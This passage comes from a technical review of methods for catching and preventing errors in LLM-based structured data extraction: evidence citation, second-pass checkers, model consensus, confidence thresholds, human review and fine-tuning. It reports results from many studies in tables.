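A stronger test is to give the model only the quoted passage and ask the same question again. If the answer changes, the passage was not enough to produce the original answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) reports this test on five collections of questions and documents. The passages GPT-4o cited reproduced its answer in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are old, and newer ones may cite better.

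Lin and colleagues also built a program that searches for a short passage that does reproduce the answer. Removing one sentence at a time would take more than two hours for a 9,000-token document, but their faster search costs about as much as the original question. The program could help the journalists they work with, who have to find officers' names in police files dozens of pages long. However, a passage can reproduce a wrong answer. A model that mistook the moral damage for psychological compensation in the full ruling may well do so again when it sees only the sentence about it.

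### A second pass

In a second pass, a model receives the document and the finished record and looks for errors. This may be easier than extraction because the model starts with candidate values. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a model that graded and corrected an extractor's values agreed with the correct records more often than the extractor did.

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what checking answers against the source changes. The study used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether clinical notes documented six symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer. The same model then checked whether the quotation given for each finding supported it, while a program checked whether the quotation occurred in the note. For negative answers, the system searched the note for evidence the first pass had missed. It sent doubtful answers back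 for correction for up to five rounds, then flagged any unresolved ones for a person to review.

| | First pass | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.764 | 0.849 |
| Recall | 0.705 | 0.702 |
| F1 | 0.733 | 0.769 |

These figures imply that findings wrongly marked as present fell from about 153 to 88, while missed findings stayed near 210. The second pass corrected 98 answers but changed 35 correct answers to wrong ones. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, it introduced more errors than it corrected. A run with Ministral 3 14B gave similar overall results. One clinician wrote all the reference labels, so some apparent errors may be matters of judgment.

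The clinical check on meaning flagged more answers than the search for quotations. Of the 367 answers sent back, 222 had evidence that failed the clinical check, and only eight had a quotation with almost no match in the note. In one case, the model had marked abdominal pain as present but supported it with an accurate quotation about rectal bleeding. The second pass changed the answer to "no".

Checkers can also approve misplaced values and cite false evidence for them. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested a model on data from ten publications that contained deliberate errors. When two columns and two sets of rows were swapped, the model approved all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers for them. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. The title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written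 clinical notes, indicates that checkers are also weak at catching omissions.

#### Errors that the checker shares

A checker that makes the same mistake as the extractor will approve the wrong value. If both treat the award for moral damage as compensation for psychological harm, the check will miss the misplaced 800,000 pesos. Using another model for the check helps only if it makes different mistakes.

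Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Models used as judges tended to overrate less accurate models because they marked shared errors as correct. Extraction has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so the 60% figure does not apply to it directly.

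*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) measures how much the errors found by two judges overlap when a model turns 714 sentences into rules about who may access what. The extractor made 31 errors. Together with a set of programmed checks, the judge Qwen3.8-27B found 26 of them, and a judge from another model family found 24. Using both judges left four errors undetected, only one fewer than using Qwen3.8-27B without the second judge. The programmed checks helped by catching a common error that left the judge no rule to examine.

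On tasks other than extraction, a review by a different model can catch more errors than a second review by the same one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

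Even a good judge is not fully consistent. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), an audit of data extracted from financial disclosures, two strict readings agreed on 86% of the records.

The cost of checking depends on how many fields each request covers. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found that a judge detected wrong fields better when it scored each field in a separate request than when it scored them all at once. With separate requests, a schema with 50 fields needs 50 requests per document. In their tests, a method sold by their company, which combines five differently worded requests per document, did better than both.

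### Agreement between extractions

A program can also compare several extractions of the same document and keep the values on which most agree. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, tested this on 30 German outpatient reports about multiple sclerosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini each extracted 18 fields per report. The program accepted a value if at least two models returned it and otherwise left the field out.

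| | Errors in 540 values | Errors on "walking aid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 60 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 7 |
| Consensus | 36 | 6 |

The consensus made 31% fewer errors than the best single model and left only three fields unresolved. It did not help with walking aids, where the models confused "no aid" with "not mentioned". The same distinction caused most of the disagreement in Murin's study.

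The consensus would have been far better if the models had made their errors independently. With error rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the probability that at least two are wrong about the same value would be

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

For these three models it is about 3.1%, or 17 of the 540 values. There were actually 36 errors, more than twice as many, so the models must often have been wrong about the same values.

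Poser and colleagues also reread the 36 errors and judged only eight to be real mistakes of content, a rate of 1.5%. They excused dates that were up to a month off and any other free-form answer that the report could justify. They did not recount the single models' errors in the same way, so the 1.5% does not show how much the consensus helped. They had also refined the prompt on the same 30 reports, and all the models are old. Three models cost about three times as much as one, but a single batch analysis of the 30 reports cost less than a dollar, while the same work took staff about five hours.

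#### Why a vote keeps a shared bias

Repeating an extraction and taking the most common answer removes random variation, but it selects the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the earlier example where null had a probability of 0.4 and no number had more than 0.3, a vote over many outputs would almost always produce null. If a demonstration had raised the probability of "10" to 0.5, the vote would almost always produce 10. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 invented content in all 40 required forms, so a vote among them would still have returned invented content.

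Voting across models has a similar limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Agreement between two prompts can be more informative when the prompts have different weaknesses. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, ran GPT-4o twice on each invoice. One prompt asked for the value of each field, which encourages the model to fill every field. The other asked the model to list what it found in the document, which made it more likely to omit inconspicuous values. A value that only the first prompt produces may be invented, and repeating that prompt might not reveal the error because the model could invent the same value again. Comparing the two outputs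 improved error detection, but both came from the same model and could share its misreadings.

### Confidence thresholds

A developer can also accept a value only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold. The usual score is the average log probability of the value's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the tokens of that one value. The score needs no extra requests, but some vendors do not provide token probabilities. Goh and Mueller could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when they ran their tests.

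Averaging can hide a token with a low probability. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.3 to the token that starts a number and 0.99 to each of the three tokens that continue it. The geometric mean is 0.73, which looks much safer than 0.3. Constrained decoding can also inflate the score. In the earlier example, allowing only a number raised the probability of "10" from 0.20 to 0.67 without any new evidence.

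A useful confidence score has to rank correct values above wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the values with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Kumar tested both properties on 267 invoice fields, of which 26.6% had been extracted incorrectly. The last column gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

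| Score | AUC | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.705 | 24.5 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 16.3 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 7.5 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 19.9 |
| Combined score, recalibrated | 0.926 | 3.4 |

A small classifier trained on labelled fields produces the combined score from token probabilities, the comparison of the two prompts, and the quality and position of the text on the page. Agreement between five runs was fairly well calibrated but hardly better than token probability at separating right values from wrong ones. A score that separates them well but is poorly calibrated can be fixed, since recalibration greatly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy and left the ranking almost unchanged.

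Jin and colleagues, who work at a bank, used labelled documents and a statistical method to choose a score threshold that limits the error rate among accepted values. With a limit of 10%, the method accepted at most 7% of fields when the score was the model's stated confidence or the agreement between five runs, and 49% to 72% when it was a combined score that included a second model's answer. A bank would probably not tolerate one wrong amount in ten, and with a limit of 5%, the method accepted only 28% of fields on real invoices, even with the combined score. The limit holds only if new documents resemble the labelled ones, so a change of supplier or form can invalidate the guarantee.

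Uncertainty has been less useful for finding omissions. Hooman and colleagues flagged 571 uncertain negative answers, but only 53 were wrong. The system's targeted review recovered five of the missed findings but introduced 35 false ones.

### Citing the rule behind each value

Some errors occur because the model applies an instruction badly. In *Hallucinations in Structured Extraction*, a preprint from July 2026, Kazlaris, Diamantaras and colleagues studied semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, when and where. They had the model cite one rule from the prompt for each answer, counted errors by cited rule, and had an optimiser rewrite the parts of the prompt associated with the most errors. This improved precision, recall and F1 without changing the model's weights.

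The cited rules predicted where errors would cluster, but they did not reliably explain individual errors. When the researchers altered the instructions, they found that the model also relied on what it had learned in training. If the model cites a rule about choosing between the expert's figure and the court's for many wrong disability percentages, a developer has good reason to rewrite that rule, but cannot conclude that it caused the error in any one ruling. A plausible citation is also no reason to accept a value. Citing a rule adds only a few tokens per value, but finding the faulty rules also requires labelled examples.

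### Choosing what a person reviews

A system that abstains on doubtful values leaves fewer errors among those it accepts, but someone has to review the rest. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong, and a confidence score ranks the values fairly well. Suppose also that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, about the rate at which participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught changed digits and values from the wrong cell.

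| Accepted without review | Errors among them | Reviewed | Errors among those | Errors left in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 800 | 32 | 200 | 68 | 46 |
| 500 | 5 | 500 | 95 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

The first 200 reviews remove 54 errors, the next 300 remove 22, and the last 500 remove only 4. The best threshold depends on how serious an error would be. An insurer might review every award above a certain amount, whatever its score, and accept more risk on smaller ones.

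The model's accuracy also limits how many values a developer can safely accept. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy with 80% of fields accepted, but this is impossible if 26.6% of all values were wrong. Only 73.4% of values would be correct, so even with a perfect confidence score, accuracy on the accepted 80% could not exceed about 92%. The 99.1% probably applies to a smaller group of high-confidence fields.

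A system that flags few answers for review can still be unreliable. Hooman and colleagues' system flagged only 61 of its answers (1.5%) for human review but missed about 210 documented findings, so most of the omissions were in answers that nobody would have reviewed. A team should have people check a random sample of accepted values, including nulls, against the whole document.

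## What supervised fine-tuning does to invented values

Supervised fine-tuning is meant to prevent errors by changing the model's weights, whereas searches, second passes and confidence thresholds can catch errors the model has already made. Two studies from 2025 report large reductions in "hallucinations", but only one tested passages that lacked the requested value. Most other studies report only precision, recall or F1.

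### What a training pair can teach

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. For a document $X$, a prompt $P$ and a correct record with tokens $y^*_1$ to $y^*_m$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y^*_i \mid X, P, y^*_{<i})$$

*PVminerLLM* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to train models on messages between patients and clinics. The loss counts only the record's tokens, so the model learns to write records rather than reproduce instructions or messages.

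Suppose null is correct for the psychological disability field, and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. That token adds 0.92 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the token adds only 0.05. Training on each such example makes null more likely for similar rulings.

The share of nulls in the training set matters most where the model cannot tell whether a value is present. Let $q$ be the share of nulls among such cases and $p$ the probability that the model gives null. The part of the average loss that depends on $p$ is

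$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If a third of these cases have null, the model learns to give null a probability of about a third. If the developer has removed every case with an absent field, the loss rewards the model for never writing null.

Training pairs also show the model which mentions to extract. If a ruling gives both the expert's 12% and the court's 10%, a few hundred consistently labelled rulings can teach the model to record the court's figure, even if the prompt doesn't state that rule. Training pairs can also teach notation. In Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, the labels turn a phrase such as "yesterday morning" in a Japanese clinic note into a calendar date for the onset of symptoms.

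Fine-tuning cannot supply a value that is missing from the input or teach a distinction that the annotators drew inconsistently. When nobody had measured a temperature, the three physicians who labelled the Japanese notes at first agreed on "fever" hardly more often than chance (kappa about 0.02). They had to settle on one definition before a model could learn it from their labels.

### Passages that lack the requested value

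Vargas and colleagues directly tested extraction when the value was absent. They collected 650 Argentine rulings from October 2023 and kept the 278 that concerned traffic accidents with injuries but no deaths. The rulings were long, so a search program first selected passages for the model to read. It found the right passage only 81% to 83% of the time, so the model often had to extract a value from a passage that did not contain it.

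GPT-4 Turbo drafted the labels and people corrected them against the full rulings, which produced 1,120 training samples. In 259 of these, nearly a quarter, the label was correct for the ruling but did not appear in the selected passage. Training on such a sample rewards the model for writing a number that is not in its input. The researchers considered relabelling these samples as empty but discarded them, leaving 861.

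They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 70B and LLaMA-3 8B with QLoRA, for three passes over the data. Training on the smaller, cleaned set gave accuracy 9.4 points higher than training on the larger one. This fits the idea that training on unsupported labels leads models to guess, but the researchers did not count invented values separately for the two sets.

The test for invented values used discarded passages, for which the correct answer was to return nothing. Fine-tuning improved the score of LLaMA-2 7B by 47.78 percentage points and that of LLaMA-2 70B by 7.78. These gains would fit a test of 90 passages, with 43 and 7 more correct answers respectively. The larger model gained less because it had invented few values before fine-tuning.

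The result is surprising if the tested models were trained on the cleaned set, because the researchers had removed the passages that lacked the requested entity. The models may have learned to copy from the passage, since every remaining label came from it. Some training passages may also have had a percentage but no amount, or the reverse, which would have given the models some examples of empty fields. The test passages came from the same rulings as the training set, so the improvement on new rulings could be smaller.

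On ordinary extraction, the benefit depended heavily on the model:

| Method | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 61.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | not fine-tuned |
| Text patterns written by hand | 39.5% | not applicable |

LLaMA-3 8B's gain of 0.6 points amounts to less than one of the 120 test samples. With perfectly selected passages, it gained 2.7 points, or about three samples. The figures for LLaMA-2 70B are less certain because the paper gives its starting accuracy as 61.7% in the abstract and 58.9% in the conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo's lead may be somewhat overstated if its draft labels influenced the people who corrected them.

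The fine-tuned models' recall was lower than their accuracy. Vargas and colleagues interpret this as caution and acknowledge that it loses a substantial part of the usable information. Some of the reduction in invented values may therefore have come with more omissions. A threshold on token probability did not reliably flag the remaining errors.

All these models are now old. The gap between LLaMA-2 7B and 70B suggests that models that already follow instructions well invent fewer values, so training has fewer to remove. But the study reports the test on absent values only for the LLaMA-2 models, so it does not show whether this holds for later ones.

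### The 89.9% reduction in clinical notes

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports an 89.9% reduction in hallucinations. The study used notes that medical students wrote for a US licensing examination, each about one of ten clinical cases. Each case has a list of features that a good note should mention, such as "epigastric discomfort". The model had to find the words in the note that express each feature, or return an empty answer if there were none.

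The baseline was Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model from 2024, with four to six demonstrations in the prompt. The researchers first fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, then added a second phase that penalized it for extracting features wrongly with high confidence and for missing features. The table gives results for 1,839 test notes with 20,360 annotated features.

| Model | "Hallucinated" features | Missing features |
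|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3,081 | 6,376 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes | 465 | 957 |
| Both phases on 700 notes | 311 | 708 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes produced 94% of the total reduction in hallucinated features. The last step used both the special penalties and seven times as many notes, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

A comparison on the same 100 notes better isolates the effect of the second phase. Under the study's more lenient matching rule, precision on the large test set rose from 97.1% to 98.2%, and recall rose from 93.4% to 96.4%. On a smaller test set, the second phase corrected 124 features but introduced errors in 88 others. The second phase therefore helped, but much less than the headline figure might suggest.

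#### What the study counted

The paper defines hallucination as extracting features that do not exist in the note, but it measures how well the model's answers match the annotators' labels. The error analysis calls every false positive a hallucination. Elsewhere, the word refers to text that a program cannot find in the note.

These definitions give different counts. Before scoring, a program discarded any extraction it could not find in the note, for both the baseline and the fine-tuned models. If the program worked as intended, few of the 3,081 "hallucinations" were made-up text. Most would have been real words from the note that the annotators had not marked for that feature.

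The examples support this reading. One note contained "Denies dyspnea", but the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing. In another, the model returned "stomach pain" where the annotators had marked "pain in the middle of his stomach". The model made a clearer error when it gave "tylenol did not help" as evidence that an asthma inhaler had brought no relief. The words about Tylenol (a painkiller) were presumably in the note, so this was a misplaced value.

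Abumelha and colleagues also examined 1,430 features and found 68 apparent false positives that the annotators had not marked but that meant the same as a feature of the case. Some of the remaining 311 errors may therefore be gaps in the labels. Fine-tuning could also have reduced the error count by teaching the model which of two equivalent phrases the annotators usually marked.

The 89.9% is thus a reduction in disagreements with the annotators, which still matters to a team that wants records in the annotators' style. It doesn't measure how often the model would invent a finding if the program did not remove unsupported text.

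The second phase also made the model underconfident. In the version trained on 100 notes, F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986 during training while average confidence stayed at about 0.84, and the average gap between confidence and performance grew from 0.060 to 0.147. A team that kept its old confidence threshold might send many correct values to reviewers, so it would need to recalibrate after fine-tuning.

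### Fewer omissions and better labels

When prompted models miss most of what they should find, fine-tuning can raise F1 considerably without preventing any invented values. Fodeh and colleagues tested this on 1,137 messages and survey responses, most of them from patients. The model had to copy each relevant passage and assign it one of eight broad codes and, where applicable, one of 26 narrower ones. For example, a passage about the cost of medicine might be coded as economic stability.

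The researchers compared QLoRA fine-tuning with a detailed prompt containing two demonstrations. They counted a returned passage as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one the annotators had marked. Each method's precision and recall imply the following errors per 100 marked passages.

| Model | Missed, prompted | Missed, fine-tuned | Wrong, prompted | Wrong, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
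| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48 | 16 | 31 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57 | 14 | 17 | 16 |

Fine-tuning raised the 70B model's F1 from 68.6 to 87.0, but it also slightly increased the number of wrong passages the model returned. The model found far more of the marked passages, while its precision stayed at about 88%. The 8B and 3B models returned fewer wrong passages after fine-tuning.

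The narrower codes improved in a different way. For every 100 correct codes, the 70B model assigned about 42 wrong ones with the prompt and 15 after fine-tuning. Training apparently taught it how the annotators separated similar categories. These errors are misclassified messages, so they do not show whether the model quoted words that the patient never wrote.

The change varied by category. Recall for economic stability rose from 23% to 85%, and precision rose too. For clinical care, recall rose from 46% to 89% but precision fell from 84% to 75%, so wrong assignments increased from about 9 to 30 per 100 true cases. Three rare codes had an F1 of zero before and after fine-tuning. A team that trains on unbalanced data should therefore check each field, because the average can hide a field that the model now fills too often or never fills.

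#### Japanese clinic notes

Yoshihara and colleagues trained on 500 notes from Japanese primary care, used 122 more to monitor the training, and tested on 151 notes from other patients. The fields covered symptoms, body temperature, vaccination and the date of onset. The few-shot prompt included 18 demonstrations and an instruction to skip any item the model could not find or was unsure about.

| Model | F1, few-shot | F1, fine-tuned |
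|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.613 | 0.822 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.863 | 0.906 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.875 | not fine-tuned |

The large Gemma model improved most on vaccination information, from 0.699 to 0.836, and on body temperature, from 0.864 to 0.944. Both categories included values that had to match the reference exactly. The model's score for headache and dizziness did not change. This suggests that the model learned more about notation and selection rules from the labels than about recognising symptoms.

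The fine-tuned Gemma model's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too small to distinguish from chance. All three models date from 2024, and the training and test notes came from the same group of clinics, so the comparison provides little evidence about current models or about clinics that write notes differently.

The study reports specificity, the share of truly negative cases that a model classifies as negative, but does not count invented values. Specificity was 96.9% for the fine-tuned 27B model and 91.8% for Claude, so their false-positive rates were 3.1% and 8.2%. The false-positive rate is closer to a rate of invention than F1 is, but a false positive could also be a symptom that the note explicitly denies. The comparison is also between two different models, not one model before and after training. The researchers found that many errors came from lists such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative",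 where it is unclear whether "negative" applies to both symptoms.

#### Dates that the note does not give

A fine-tuned model can still fill a field with a value it inferred rather than found in the text. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on summaries from a hospital in Taiwan. Fine-tuning substantially raised F1 for extraction from single sentences. But when a note mentioned an outpatient visit and a later admission without giving the admission date, the model occasionally entered the visit date as the admission date.

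A check that searches the note for that date would find it and accept it. The study gives examples of this error but no rate, so it does not show whether fine-tuning made it more or less common.

The choice of training and test cases may also affect such errors. Some summaries described "several episodes" without a number, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of that field, so the accuracy figures do not show how the models would handle such summaries. For the latest hospitalisation, the label "none" covered cases with no available information, so the models did have an alternative to inventing a value in that field.

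### Soft prompts

Soft prompts are a middle option between written prompts and full fine-tuning. They are trained on the same loss as full fine-tuning, so in principle they can also teach a model when to return null and which mentions count. But they have far fewer trainable parameters, so a small model may not adapt enough.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, compared the approaches on drug information and social circumstances in clinical notes. They tested seven models, with up to 8.9 billion weights, under four training methods:

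- ordinary fine-tuning without a prompt
- fine-tuning with a written question, such as "What drug is mentioned in the text?"
- training a soft prompt and the model's weights together
- training a soft prompt while the weights stayed fixed

The soft prompt consisted of trainable vectors in every layer of the model as well as before the input. Training it together with the model's weights gave the best scores for finding clinical concepts, an F1 of 0.912 on drugs and 0.860 on social circumstances. On the drug data, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.4 points on average and fine-tuning with a written question by only 0.6.

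With fixed weights, a model with 345 million parameters fell far behind, while models with billions of parameters became competitive. The 8.9-billion-parameter model with fixed weights also performed best when trained on notes from one hospital system and tested on notes from another. Keeping the weights fixed may have prevented the model from adapting too closely to the first system's notes.

These results cannot show whether invented text changed, because the models only marked passages in the note. A later study from December 2023, *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines*, used soft prompts with GatorTronGPT, a clinical language model that writes its answers. It kept the model's weights fixed and trained separate soft prompts for seven tasks. Such a model can invent values, so a developer who uses a soft prompt for extraction needs the same test on absent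 fields as one who fine-tunes.

### Labels that teach the wrong behaviour

Training can make extraction worse if the labels do not match the text. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, studied one form of mismatch. Developers sometimes create training data by giving a language model a set of facts and having it write a text that expresses them. If the model adds a fact of its own, the text contains something that the labels lack. With $T$ as the labelled facts and $T_C$ as the facts in the finished text, the additions are

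$$H = T_C \setminus T$$

In one example, the label records only that Ted lives in New York, but the language model invented an extra detail in the text, that the city has 8.4 million inhabitants. If the schema includes population, training on this pair teaches the extractor to omit a population that the text states.

The researchers tested this with two older types of model that classify relations in a text instead of writing a record. For documents, they compared an early set of labels, averaging 12.5 facts per document, with a corrected set for the same texts, averaging 28.1. For sentences, they started with complete labels and either deleted one fact per item or added an unlabelled text from another item.

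| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, corrected labels | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| Documents, incomplete labels | 94.9% | 29.6% |
| Sentences, complete labels | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Sentences, one fact deleted | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Sentences, unlabelled text added | 93.1% | 73.0% |

Incomplete labels lowered recall by 19 to 39 points. Precision changed much less and rose for documents, so a team that measured only precision might conclude that training had made the model safer. Additions that the schema did not cover had little effect. Rogulsky and colleagues also built two detectors that separated clean texts from texts with additions, with F1 scores of 83.8% and 92.2%. A developer could use such detectors to remove many faulty pairs before training.

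The discarded samples in the Argentine study had the opposite fault. Their labels contained values that the passages lacked, and training on such pairs encourages a model to invent values. Replacing the unsupported values with null corrects this fault, whereas labels that omit facts need those facts added.

#### Training sets in which every field has an answer

Fine-tuning on correct labels can also train a model to give an answer when the paper contains none. The review *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* describes models fine-tuned on reports of randomised controlled trials. When given papers about other kinds of studies, these models made up details that a trial report would normally contain. A model might, for instance, have learned to report a number of participants per treatment group for every paper, because every paper in its training set had one.

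The review summarises this finding from another study and gives no rate. But the mechanism follows from the training loss, because such a training set has no example in which null is the correct value for a standard field. Tests on more trial reports would not reveal the problem, so a team should also test a fine-tuned model on documents of the wrong type and on documents with nothing to extract, like those in Usman's experiment.

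#### Facts the model did not know

Training on a correct label can still do harm if the label is neither in the input passage nor something the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions without a document, varying how many of the training answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those it already knew, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other facts it had known before training. Stopping training early avoided most of the added errors.

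Extraction differs because the document normally supplies the answer, so a new name or amount in a ruling used for training should do no harm if the model can copy it. The finding is more relevant to schemas that require values from memory, such as the SNOMED CT codes that Born and colleagues studied, and to labels that annotators filled in from outside the passage. Both cases train the model to produce values that it cannot find in its input.

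Before training, a developer can search for such labels with the same kind of program that later checks evidence spans. Labels that the program cannot find in the input need checking, because some will be inferred categories or converted dates. If the input does not support a value, changing the label to null removes the reward for guessing it and adds an example of an absent field. Vargas and colleagues discarded their 259 unsupported samples, so they did not test whether relabelling them would have reduced invention further.

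## What supervised fine-tuning does to prompt sensitivity

Developers usually put the same prompt before every document in a fine-tuning set, so training doesn't establish how the model will respond to a differently worded prompt.

### Why a single training prompt could help or hurt

With a fixed prompt $P_0$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,\,Y^*)}\left[\log p_\theta(Y^* \mid X, P_0)\right]$$

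where the average runs over the training documents $X$ and their correct records $Y^*$. The loss does not depend on what the model does under any other prompt, so two quite different models can reach the same value. One has learned to turn rulings into records whatever the prompt, because a prompt that never changes carries no information about which record is correct. The other has learned to do so only when it sees the words of $P_0$, and otherwise behaves much as it did before.

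Suppose a team trains on the prompt "Fill in the five fields and write null where the ruling gives no value", and this raises the probability of null from 0.4 to 0.95 for a psychological disability percentage that the ruling doesn't give. If a colleague later rewrites the prompt, the first model still gives null a probability of 0.95, but the second might give it 0.5. Software that samples tokens would then output an invented percentage in half of the runs, even though training had seemed to fix the error.

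Both outcomes are plausible. LoRA adds the same matrices to the weights for every input, so its effect should partly carry over to other prompts. But the words of $P_0$ occur in every training example, so the model can learn to rely on them. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) cites work by Aissi and colleagues in which adapting a model to one prompt made it perform worse under other wordings.

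### Ten paraphrases of one question

Choi measured the effect directly in August 2026, on a task where the model received a search query and a passage and had to label the passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Although this is not extraction, it resembles filling a single category field with two allowed values. It involves no nulls, lists or copied text.

The main tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Choi fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using one of two prompts throughout each run. The short prompt contained only the question of whether the passage answers the query. The detailed prompt added a definition of relevance and a rule excluding passages that only share the query's topic. Choi repeated each run with three random seeds.

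For the test, GPT-5.5 drafted paraphrases of the task. Choi screened and revised them by hand to produce ten, none identical to a training prompt. With each paraphrase, the model ranked 100 candidate passages per query by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten paraphrases.

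| Model | Mean score before | After, short prompt | After, detailed prompt | Sensitivity before | After, short prompt | After, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning cut the prompt sensitivity of the two smaller models by 54% to 71%, much more than chance would explain. Before training, the 1.7B model scored between 0.200 and 0.475 depending on the paraphrase. After training on the short prompt, its lowest score on any paraphrase was 0.480.

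The 8B model was already fairly stable, and its change in sensitivity was not distinguishable from zero after training on either the short or the detailed prompt. But sensitivity was 0.0103 higher after training on the detailed prompt than on the short one (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the difference had the same direction for all three seeds. A third training prompt, which also spelled out criteria for relevance, differed from the short one by almost the same amount (0.0106). The average score rose with both the short and the detailed prompt, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the difference in stability.

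Choi leaves the cause open because the training prompts differ in both length and detail. After training on the detailed prompt, about half of the variance across paraphrases came from one that begins "Does the passage answer the query?" That training lowered the 8B model's score under this paraphrase from 0.702 to 0.690, whereas training on the short prompt raised it to 0.727. The short prompt contains almost the same phrase, so the model may rely on wording it saw in training, but one paraphrase is not enough to establish that.

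Two models from other families gave mixed results. Fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of Gemma 2 9B from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short prompt and to 0.0083 with the detailed one. This matches the pattern for Qwen3 8B, but the changes are too small to rule out chance. Mistral 7B barely changed, going from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with the short prompt and 0.0155 with the detailed one, although it started out more sensitive than Qwen3 8B and so had more room to improve. A model's size and starting sensitivity therefore do not reliably predict how fine-tuning will affect its sensitivity.

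#### A reversal between scoring methods

Choi also tested Qwen3 8B on product search, where the model decides whether a product matches a query. This time Choi determined the model's answer in two ways, by letting it write a label and by taking the label with the higher probability. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across ten prompts.

| How Choi obtained the answer | Before | After training on prompt 1 | After training on prompt 10 |
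|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the label | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| More probable label | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

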